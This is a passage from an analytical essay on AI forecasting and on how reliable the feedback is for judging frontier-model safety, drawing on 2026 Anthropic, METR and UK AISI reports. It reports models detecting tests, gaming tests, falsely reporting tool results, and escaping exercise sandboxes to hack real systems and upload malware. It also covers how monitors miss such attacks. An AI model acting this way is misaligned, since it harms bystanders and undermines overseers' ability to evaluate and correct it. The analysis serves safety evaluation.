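Todd gives two main reasons for underestimating progress. One is that AI began to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the new pace would last. Todd's forecasts often fell about halfway between the old pace and the new one, but the new pace continued. A halfway forecast is reasonable for someone who can't tell which pace will hold, but it will be wrong either way. In Hogarth's terms, this is a mismatch, because people had learned from one period and had to forecast another.

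But forecasters were already too cautious in 2022. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares the tournament's predictions with Epoch AI's figures for how fast spending on training AI models would grow. The superforecasters' range was 6.4% to 11% a year, and Epoch's was 34% to 91.4%. Over five years, the superforecasters' figures imply growth by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7, and Epoch's by a factor of about 4 to 26. People who expected spending to grow so slowly would naturally expect slow progress in AI.

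Todd also misread benchmark scores by treating a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, when on the curve that benchmarks tend to follow it is about as large as the rise from 10% to 20%. If a model solves 2% of a test's problems, and its odds of solving a typical problem (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) double every four months, its score will be about 14% after a year. Someone who extends this in a straight line will predict 26% after two years and 38% after three, but the actual scores will be about 57% and 91%. This error makes progress look slow at first and then surprisingly fast, although the underlying rate never changed. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and reports better forecasts since then. This is encouraging, but the evidence covers one person and less than a year.

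Bad luck is another possible explanation, and Alexander mentions that some experts don't think there is a problem to explain. Several wrong forecasts about AI may amount to little more than one, because the same improvement in models can raise every benchmark score at once. If the four AI results in the 2022 tournament had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. If the results were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. In that case, the experts' errors wouldn't be very surprising, but the superforecasters' would be harder to put down to luck.

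Luck is also a weaker explanation when the error recurs. Forecasters who expected too little in 2022 could have corrected for it by 2024, and again by 2026, but Alexander notes that the best forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. A faster trend and a misread scale explain this better than luck does. Even so, the evidence covers only a few years of one technology. If progress slows in 2027, forecasters who have learned to expect more could overestimate it.

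The panel's superforecasters seem to be learning. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, they raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as the experts raised theirs. They also came to expect models with an eight-hour time horizon by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

### Did company leaders know better?

Todd suggests that anyone who assumed company leaders' predictions for the next six months would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. However, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent predictions, had settled five forecasts by September 2026 and counted only one as a hit. Three of the four misses came from company leaders: Dario Amodei of Anthropic on AI writing 90% of code, Elon Musk on AI surpassing any human in intelligence by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI on AI agents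 joining the workforce that year.

These assessments are compatible because the website counts a prediction that comes true six months late as a miss, while Todd counts it as nearly right. Todd's approach is better for judging who understood the pace of progress, but it is more forgiving, because AI was bound to reach some of the predicted milestones eventually.

Some of the leaders' accuracy may come from seeing models months before the public does, since they can base their predictions of the next release partly on what they have seen. This should help much more with six-month forecasts than with five-year ones. Early access can't be essential, though, because the 421 survey respondents predicted several benchmarks well without it.

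Leaders can also help make their predictions come true. A chief executive who expects AI to write most code can spend more on training models to write code, which is another treatment effect. It is harder for that executive to bring about a scientific discovery or change public opinion, so forecasts about those would be a better test of forecasting skill.

Optimism may also have helped AI company leaders' forecasts. People who believed in fast progress were more likely to start or lead AI companies, and leaders have reasons to sound confident to investors and recruits. If they would have predicted fast progress whatever the evidence, they would still have looked good over these 18 months, but they would have done badly in a slow period, much as the climate experts did on carbon capture.

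One way to tell skill from optimism is to check whether leaders also know where progress will be slow. A skilled forecaster would predict fast progress in mathematics but little effect on employment, while an optimist would predict rapid change in both. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on jobs or economic growth by now. Leaders have made too few precise predictions of this sort to score, and their bold ones haven't been resolved. For example, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes Anthropic's official forecast that AI will match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. For now, a cautious reader could expect what leaders predict, but somewhat later, without treating their predictions as proof of good judgment about anything else.

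### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems have become excellent forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute compares them with superforecasters on a test called ForecastBench. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, the institute reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best one, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets, which often concern one-off events. The human forecasts date from 2024, though, so the institute must estimate how superforecasters would do on newer questions.

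The forecasting platform Metaculus compares people and AI systems on the same current questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. A year earlier, the professionals had led by about 20 points. The best individual people are still slightly ahead, since four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

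Many people expected AI to take longer to match top forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes a disagreement between the statistician Nate Silver, who thought it would take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who thought it would take one or two. Cowen was right, as were the people who simply extended the trend in AI systems' scores. According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, that trend had long pointed to 2026 or 2027.

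AI systems that make forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. Alexander calls the field a "forecasting anomaly", because methods that work well on other subjects seem to fail there. One likely reason is that these systems depend on past cases. They are particularly good at looking up large amounts of data and working out how often something happens, which helps with share prices or election results. AI progress offers fewer precedents, and the older ones come from a slower period. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that the field lacks resolved forecasts that would show how well calibrated predictions about AGI are. AI systems also learn from what people have written, so they may have picked up people's tendency to expect too little progress.

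Good scores on ordinary questions may not carry over to decisions either. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. A company deciding whether to release a model also faces a conditional question, because it needs to know how likely serious harm is if it releases the model and how likely it is if it waits.

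## What feedback do people who judge frontier model safety receive?

Deciding whether to release a model requires judging whether particular outputs are harmful, whether the model has a dangerous capability, whether it will behave in use as it did in tests, and whether the risk of a catastrophe is low. People get very different feedback on each of these judgments, so a reviewer could have expertise in one and little in another, much as auditors are better with accounts receivable than with fraud. Nobody has measured how reliable the cues are for most of these judgments, so the entries in the table are rough.

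| Judgment | Validity of the cues | Speed and accuracy of feedback | Number of cases | Stability between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this output harmful? | High for obvious harm, lower for technical subjects | Fast, but mostly other people's opinions | Thousands or more | High |
| Does the model have a dangerous capability? | High when it succeeds at a task, lower when it fails | Fast after a success, slow or absent after a failure | Many tests of each model | Low, because capabilities grow |
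| Will it behave in use as it did in tests? | Uncertain, because the model may notice the tests | Fast for common failures, slow for rare ones | Very many conversations, few serious incidents | Moderate between similar models |
| Is catastrophic risk low? | Unknown | None, except that no catastrophe has happened | One per release | Unknown |

People who review model outputs can see the whole answer and get colleagues' ratings the same day, and a threat from one model looks much like a threat from another. But reviewers usually learn only whether their colleagues agree, and seldom whether anyone was hurt. Not knowing about harm matters little when the output is an abusive message, but two reviewers could agree about detailed chemistry advice and both be wrong about whether it would help someone make a weapon.

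Tests of dangerous capabilities give clearer feedback when a model succeeds than when it fails. If a model finds a working attack on a web browser, the testers know that it can, but a failure may only mean that they gave it poor instructions or too little time. A success can also mislead. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did well on a 2025 mathematics competition without writing out any reasoning, although most of the problems take experienced people at least ten minutes. This could have meant that it could reason at length in secret. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) attributes the score to leaked test material. On problems that hadn't leaked, the model had a 50% chance of solving ones that take people only about three minutes.

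Testers are also short of time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the pace of development and the cost of computing are putting pressure on evaluators as capabilities get harder to measure.

### When a model notices the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell when it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Driving examiners have a similar problem, because people drive more carefully with an examiner in the car.

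In 2025, Anthropic tested a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in three kinds of extreme scenario to see whether it would commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) quotes the outcome from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the model. In all three kinds of scenario, the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, and Anthropic suspected that it also noticed when it didn't say so. The company didn't report the full results because it didn't trust them to show what the model would do in a real situation. This left a gap in the feedback reviewers received, which was probably better than giving them misleading results.

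Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reasoned about whether it was in a test roughly as much as its predecessor, Opus 4.5, did. Anthropic found that this reasoning moderately affected the model's behaviour, mainly its willingness to help with harmful requests. The company didn't think the effect was hiding important problems, because it had improved its tests, examined the model's internal workings and observed its behaviour in pilot use.

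A simple calculation shows how much evaluation awareness could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of difficult situations when it thinks they are real and in 1% when it thinks they are tests, and that it recognises 90% of tests. The testers will measure a rate of:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

The rate in real use is 10%, about five times the rate in the tests. Running 10,000 tests would reduce the margin of error to about 0.3 percentage points, but the estimate would still be about 2%.

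Models can also mistake a real situation for a test. In September 2026 Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When researchers reran parts of the exercise with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model was more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

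Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models' reasoning referred to a simulation. It now thinks it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote. A reviewer who accepts "it thought it was a test" as an explanation could be making the same mistake.

Anthropic has since built simulations that resemble the incidents. In one, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. When the newer models acted harmfully in a copy of the Mythos 5 incident, they always said first that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. They might therefore behave better on the real internet than in these tests. But they might also have used the simulation as an excuse, as Mythos 5 seems to have done, so the tests can't establish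 how they would behave there.

### Different tools, users and safeguards

Even if models never noticed they were being tested, they would meet different people and have different tools after release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave Mythos 5 an exercise with internet access turned on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. That is 21%, but with so few runs the long-run rate for this exercise could plausibly be from about 10% to 35%. We can infer very little from this about how the model behaves when a customer uses it, with its safeguards on, to tidy a spreadsheet.

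UK AISI had allowed internet access to match the tools of a real attacker, but it has now tightened its controls (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic went further and cut web access in all its internal tests, Rijo reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026). These changes protect bystanders but make the tests less like real use, so good behaviour in them is weaker evidence of how a model would behave with full internet access.

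Testers also can't foresee every situation. Before the 2026 incidents, Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and couldn't be solved within the permitted systems. Vending-Bench 2, a business simulation that wasn't meant to test safety, revealed mildly concerning behaviour in Opus 4.6 that the company hadn't expected from the main safety tests.

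After release, safeguards create a treatment effect. Suppose a company's filters stop 95% of serious incidents. A model that would cause two a year without the filters will cause an average of 0.1 a year with them, so about nine years in ten will pass without an incident. In those years, the reviewer who approved the model will look as good as one who approved a harmless model. The company can learn more by counting what the filters block, or by testing the model without them, as the Institute did.

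A company learns even less about a model that it holds back from general release. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, largely because of the model's skill at hacking.

### Does experience with one model apply to the next?

Reviewers learn from past models and judge new ones, so their experience is only useful if the new models are similar to the past ones. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report tries to show that Opus 4.6 was similar enough.

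The argument starts with Opus 4.5, which customers and Anthropic's staff had used widely, including for high-stakes work. If that model had consistently pursued dangerous goals of its own, Anthropic would have expected to see warning signs, and it had seen none. Opus 4.6 had similar training and abilities, so it was very unlikely to have such goals either. A dramatic change between the two models was unlikely, and tests would probably have caught a smaller one.

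Anthropic also compared how its past models behaved in internal testing and after public release, and found no major, safety-relevant changes. One earlier model, for example, had a habit of writing code that contained the answers a test expected, and such problems generally showed up before release as well as after. This is the best evidence in the report that the learning setting matches the target setting, at least for failures that people notice.

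Anthropic doesn't rely on continuity alone, and it accepts that the argument can't show that all its future models will be safe. The argument requires an earlier model that had similar training, wasn't dramatically less capable and had a long record without warning signs. A model that hid its goals for many months would also meet these requirements, though Anthropic considers this very unlikely unless earlier models had tried something similar and failed.

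The similarity didn't last long. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, the same month as the risk report. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes a "striking leap" in test scores over Opus 4.6. For the first time, the company spent 24 hours reviewing a model's alignment (roughly, whether its goals and behaviour are what the developers intended) before allowing wide internal use. It later judged the risk from misaligned models to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic respected the limits of its own argument, but its experience with Opus 4.5 had become much less relevant within weeks.

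The argument also depends on people noticing the warning signs. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious flaw, and that the flaw would cause three incidents. If people notice half of such incidents, they will miss all three 12.5% of the time (0.5³), and a clean record lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 1.4%. If they notice only one incident in ten, they will miss all three 73% of the time, and a clean record lowers the chance only to 7.5%.

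### Incidents that nobody noticed

One of the four hacking incidents happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. The incident was already in Anthropic's own records when the company published its risk report about Opus 4.6 in February, but Anthropic didn't find it until August.

An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the January case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious. It reported no sign that the models in any of the incidents had goals beyond the exercise. The January case therefore doesn't contradict the claim that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goals of its own, but it weakens the assumption that people would soon notice a serious failure. By August, it was too late for reviewers to use the discovery to judge Opus 4.6 before release, and Anthropic had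 significantly changed its training methods.

A smaller case shows how an affected organisation can miss an incident too. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of behaviour:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee
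- using link-shortening services to get around the limits of a web tool

Some cases involved US government websites, and Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

The sensitive forms included a tip about an unsolved murder. On July 18, Anthropic had asked Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about a killing. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself took more than two months to discover the tip.

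In February, Anthropic had expected affected users to report a significant fraction of highly consequential incidents, even where it wasn't monitoring its models. A single false tip isn't highly consequential, and detectives would have been more likely to notice it if it had sent them to the wrong house. But the police website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, which prevented both the harm and any report of it.

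### How many quiet releases are enough?

A company might point out that it has released many models without causing a catastrophe. How much this proves depends on the number of releases.

Suppose that each release has the same chance, p, of causing a serious incident, independently of the others. The chance of n releases in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a record this good would happen only 5% of the time:

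(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Comparable releases without an incident | 95% upper bound on the rate | Time needed at one release a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 10 months |
| 30 | 9.5% | 2.5 years |
| 100 | 3% | About 8 years |
| 300 | 1% | 25 years |
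| 3,000 | 0.1% | 250 years |

A company would need about 300 releases to show from its record alone that the risk of a catastrophe is below 1% per release, and most people would want the risk to be far lower than that. The releases also have to be comparable, so early models provide little evidence if they were too weak to cause a catastrophe. If people noticed only half of the incidents, the company would need twice as many releases.

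After ten releases without an incident, the true rate could be at the upper bound of 26% or practically zero, and there may be good reasons to believe that it is low. For example, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 wasn't good enough at long, complicated plans to do much harm under its safeguards. That argument depends on the model's capabilities, and reviewers get better feedback on capabilities than on the risk of catastrophe. But the argument gets weaker as models improve, so reviewers can't keep relying on it.

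Other industries estimate the risk of unprecedented disasters by breaking them into smaller failures. A 1975 study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did this for reactors. If a pump fails 1% of the times it is needed, and its backup independently fails 1% of the time, both will fail 0.01% of the time. Engineers can test pumps thousands of times to measure how often they fail, even if no reactor has ever melted down.

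This method is hard to apply to AI, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts. It works when engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail, which they can't do for general-purpose models in open-ended settings. Researchers have written detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes, but they have few precedents and limited methods for estimating how likely those scenarios are.

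A model and its monitor may not fail independently, either. When Anthropic checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the hacking incidents, one type, which read the model's reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. If a model and its monitor can fail for the same reason, multiplying their failure rates will underestimate the risk that both fail.

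### Can small failures warn of large ones?

The feedback on common failures is much better. If a new model invents facts or deletes files without asking, Anthropic's employees will probably report it within days, and customers will complain by email, on social media or with the thumbs-down button. The rule of three also helps, because each conversation counts as a case. If reviewers check a million randomly chosen conversations and never find a particular failure, its rate in that model's ordinary use is probably below three in a million. They learn less from this about unusual situations or the next model.

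Monitoring can also speed up feedback on some rarer failures. After the hacking incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. If it works, people will learn of such attempts in moments instead of months.

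It is harder to know what monitors miss. In February, an automated supervisor was flagging about 10,000 items a week in the coding work that Anthropic's employees did with Claude. After further filtering, a researcher reviewed summaries and about 20 full transcripts. In trials, the supervisor caught 91% of 187 artificial attacks, all 37 in a set from AISI and 98% of 46 in another set. It also caught all five attacks that researchers had made by editing real sessions, which were probably the most realistic. By the same calculation as for releases, it could still miss as many as 45% of attacks like these five. Monitoring could also become less informative. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor, including their visible reasoning, are weakening.

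Optimists can reply that reviewers don't need to see a catastrophe if smaller failures give enough warning. In case studies from summer 2026, Anthropic argued that concrete failures, such as a model altering records or mislabelling a transcript, let developers measure similar behaviour and build safeguards against it.

The hacking incidents partly support this. Anthropic traced them to biased reasoning and recklessness, and it had already described milder forms of both. In a business simulation, Claude Fable 5 had called price-fixing unethical, then made excuses for doing it. Mythos Preview had searched for users' login details in ways it shouldn't have. Opus 4.6 had sometimes sent unauthorised emails or been too aggressive in collecting account access tokens. Extra alignment training made biased reasoning less common on a test that Anthropic had kept separate from the training, which is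 some evidence that developers can reduce this type of failure.

But the milder failures hadn't shown how bad the serious ones would be. Anthropic says that it saw no warning of misalignment this severe in its pre-release tests, and that the incidents changed its view of how much harm these known weaknesses could do. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know both what kinds of failure might occur and how severe they could become.

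The right warnings are also easy to pick out afterwards. The assessment of Opus 4.6 lists many other problems, including false reports of tool results and small amounts of help with chemical weapons in simulated tests. A reviewer who had treated every one as a sign of disaster would have predicted the hacking incidents, but also many things that haven't happened. We would need to count the false alarms, as with the nurses who sensed infections early. Companies could start by asking reviewers at each release which minor problems they expect to become serious and how likely each one is to do so, then checking the answers a year later.

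## How reliable is staff judgment when it supports a release decision?

AI companies already ask their staff to judge what new models can do, and in one case the main question, a summary of the answers and an outside review are public. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it had to decide whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Anthropic treats this ability as a warning sign because models that can do AI research might speed up AI progress so much that people cannot assess the risks in time.

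### A survey of 16 people

Anthropic had built automated tests that any model able to do a researcher's job should pass, so a failure would suggest that a model lacked this ability. Opus 4.6 passed most of them. One test involved speeding up a piece of machine learning code. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make the code 300 times faster. Opus 4.6 made it 427 times faster, using experimental scaffolding (the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work). The model failed a few tests, such as writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, but Anthropic concluded that most of the tests could no longer help to rule out the ability to do a researcher's job.

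The company instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether three months of work on scaffolding and tools would probably turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of Anthropic's models, but this one deliberately included other researchers and people who maintain infrastructure.

Eleven people answered that this was unlikely, three that it was likely, and two that the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had answered "likely" or "already", because some of their other answers seemed inconsistent with a yes. For example, some had answered that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that each of the five either had had a different or easier threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection.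 In its February risk report, Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

The staff also said that the model had enough "raw power" to finish some week-long tasks in less than a day with help, but that it struggled to revise its plans and lacked "taste", such as a sense for simple solutions. Their estimates of the productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700%.

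Anthropic called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model". As a precaution, it wrote the analysis of misalignment risks that its policy requires for models that cross the threshold, and it already had the required security in place. These measures would have reduced the damage from a wrong survey result. But the survey was the main support for the risk report's claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

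### METR's objections

METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, checked this claim in the spring. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was very low but finds the evidence in the risk report inadequate to establish this.

One problem was that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 49%. Even if all 16 people had chosen it, their answers would have been compatible with a substantial risk.

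The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Staff were told in the introduction that the survey was one of the main inputs to the threshold decision. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

METR also worried that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five people hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But selective follow-up can bias a result even without pressure, because checking only the alarming answers can make the result more reassuring but not less. If two of the 11 people who said no had also misunderstood the question, perhaps by imagining a more senior researcher, their answers would have stood because nobody contacted them.

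One of the five never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up. METR (2026) explains in a summary of its original review that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no. The correct result was 15 people below 50% and one with no answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the risk report.

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because ruling out full automation doesn't rule out an enormous speed-up in progress. That could still happen if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction of research. METR also wanted an explicit argument for Anthropic's assumption that AI research would become automated before other dangerous fields.

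### A correct conclusion and a weak method

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, mainly its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. This evidence emerged after the release, so the people who made the decision didn't have it.

A method can give the right answer without being reliable, especially when one answer is much more likely from the start. Suppose that before the survey there was a 10% chance that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, and that if it couldn't, the survey would be reassuring 95% of the time. How much we learn from a reassuring survey then depends on how often the survey would also be reassuring if the model could replace one.

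| Chance of a reassuring survey if the model is capable | Chance that the model is capable, after a reassuring survey |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 3.4% |
| 60% | 6.6% |
| 95% | 10% |

In the last row, the survey is worthless because it would almost always be reassuring, yet the conclusion "not capable" would still be right nine times out of ten. METR's objections give reason to think that the real survey belongs somewhere below the top row. Nobody knows how far below, because Anthropic has never surveyed staff who were using a model that could definitely do the job.

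METR had relied on later evidence before. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe through misaligned actions was very low, but added that it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents. Nobody had yet noticed the January hacking incident in Anthropic's own records. METR's statement was still accurate, because that incident happened in a cybersecurity exercise rather than in public use. But the fact that it went unnoticed is a reason to give somewhat less weight to a few weeks without known incidents.

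### Why METR distrusts self-reports

A randomised trial that METR ran in 2025 led it to doubt that Anthropic's staff could answer such questions accurately. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects, which they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, according to the trial's abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

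The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

The developers knew when they had finished each task, but never found out how long it would have taken with AI if they had worked without it, or the reverse. Without this comparison, they could use AI every day and keep a false impression of how much it helped. METR could make the comparison because it had randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI.

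The trial is a good reason to doubt that people are accurate about AI's effect on their work, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's staff underestimated the model in the survey. Estimating one's own speed is different from judging whether a model could replace a colleague. The developers in the trial also overrated AI. If Anthropic's staff did the same, they would have been too quick to say that the model could do the job, which would make their "no" more convincing.

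### What has changed since the trial

The 19% slowdown is now out of date. In August 2025, METR started a second experiment covering more than 800 tasks, with 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

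Leaving a few tasks out of an experiment can hide a large benefit from AI. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take ten hours each with or without AI, and two that each take 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. AI would cut the total from 120 hours to 84, a saving of 30%. If the developer submits only the first eight tasks, the experiment will show no saving.

METR has since tried other methods, each with its own weakness:

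- **Work records.** METR (2026) used transcripts from seven of its technical staff to estimate how much faster they completed tasks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, but the analysis treats them as a soft upper limit on the real benefit.
- **A larger survey.** METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their use of AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording. One reason for the difference is that people use AI for jobs that weren't worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data.
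- **A fixed task.** In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program, using either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot covers one task and compares two models, so it doesn't show how people would have done without AI.

AI now probably saves many developers time, but it isn't clear that they have become better at judging how much. In the larger survey, seven people gave at least two answers claiming that AI made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR could check public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's employees reported lower gains than any other group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made their estimates more accurate, or it may have led them to correct too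 much.

### Surveys and outside reviews of later models

Anthropic surveyed its staff again before it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026. Anthropic says the survey wasn't the main evidence this time.

| | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Mythos Preview (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff surveyed | 16 | 18 |
| Said it could already replace an entry-level researcher | 2 | 1 |
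| Gave it at least an even chance with three months' work | 3 | 4 |
| Did Anthropic follow up the alarming answers? | Yes | No |
| Productivity with the model, compared with no AI | 2 times (median) | About 4 times (geometric mean) |
| Main basis for the conclusion | The survey | Qualitative judgment from daily use |

Anthropic thought that talking to the people who gave alarming answers would again reduce the number of such answers, but it left the answers unchanged. METR's objection about selective follow-up therefore applies less to the Mythos Preview figures.

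The share of people who gave one of the two alarming answers was almost the same for both models, at 31% and 28%, although Mythos Preview was far more capable. The similar answers make sense if both models were well short of replacing a researcher. But the question may also have been too crude to detect a large improvement, or the sample too small to show a real change in opinion. Staff had noticed that the new model was better, since their productivity estimates rose.

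Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety policy, made the main judgment. The officer talked to employees, watched how research was going and concluded that Mythos Preview didn't seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. Anthropic described this as an informed decision whose basis was hard to show to others, and it was less confident in the conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

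Anthropic also checked each of several staff claims, made in the first weeks of internal use, that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. It found that the contributions were real but smaller or different from what people had first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a person's idea. Anthropic acknowledges that it checked only the positive claims, which is the same kind of selective follow-up as in the Opus 4.6 survey. This check wouldn't have found any contributions that staff had overlooked.

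Several organisations outside Anthropic, including METR and Epoch AI, tested Mythos Preview before its limited release. In one outside test, the model rediscovered four of the five key insights from an unpublished machine learning project, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. An experienced engineer would probably have needed several days to a week to find, build and test the four. This result is better evidence than an impression, though the task was unusually easy to check.

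Outside review isn't a fixed part of every assessment. Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026, and the blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of it but hadn't.

Other developers have also let outsiders examine their models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR (2026) mentions in a progress report that it also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. A company can compare its staff's impressions with the results of such tests, but someone at the company still has to decide whether the results are good enough.

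Over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, a small METR team investigated whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They examined internal data, interviewed about 15 employees and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

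Readers can't fully check this result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. In the spring review, Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it didn't remove anything. An outside reviewer has less reason than an employee to favour a release, but when the evidence is secret, the public has to trust the reviewer's judgment as well as the company's.

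### The case for relying on staff

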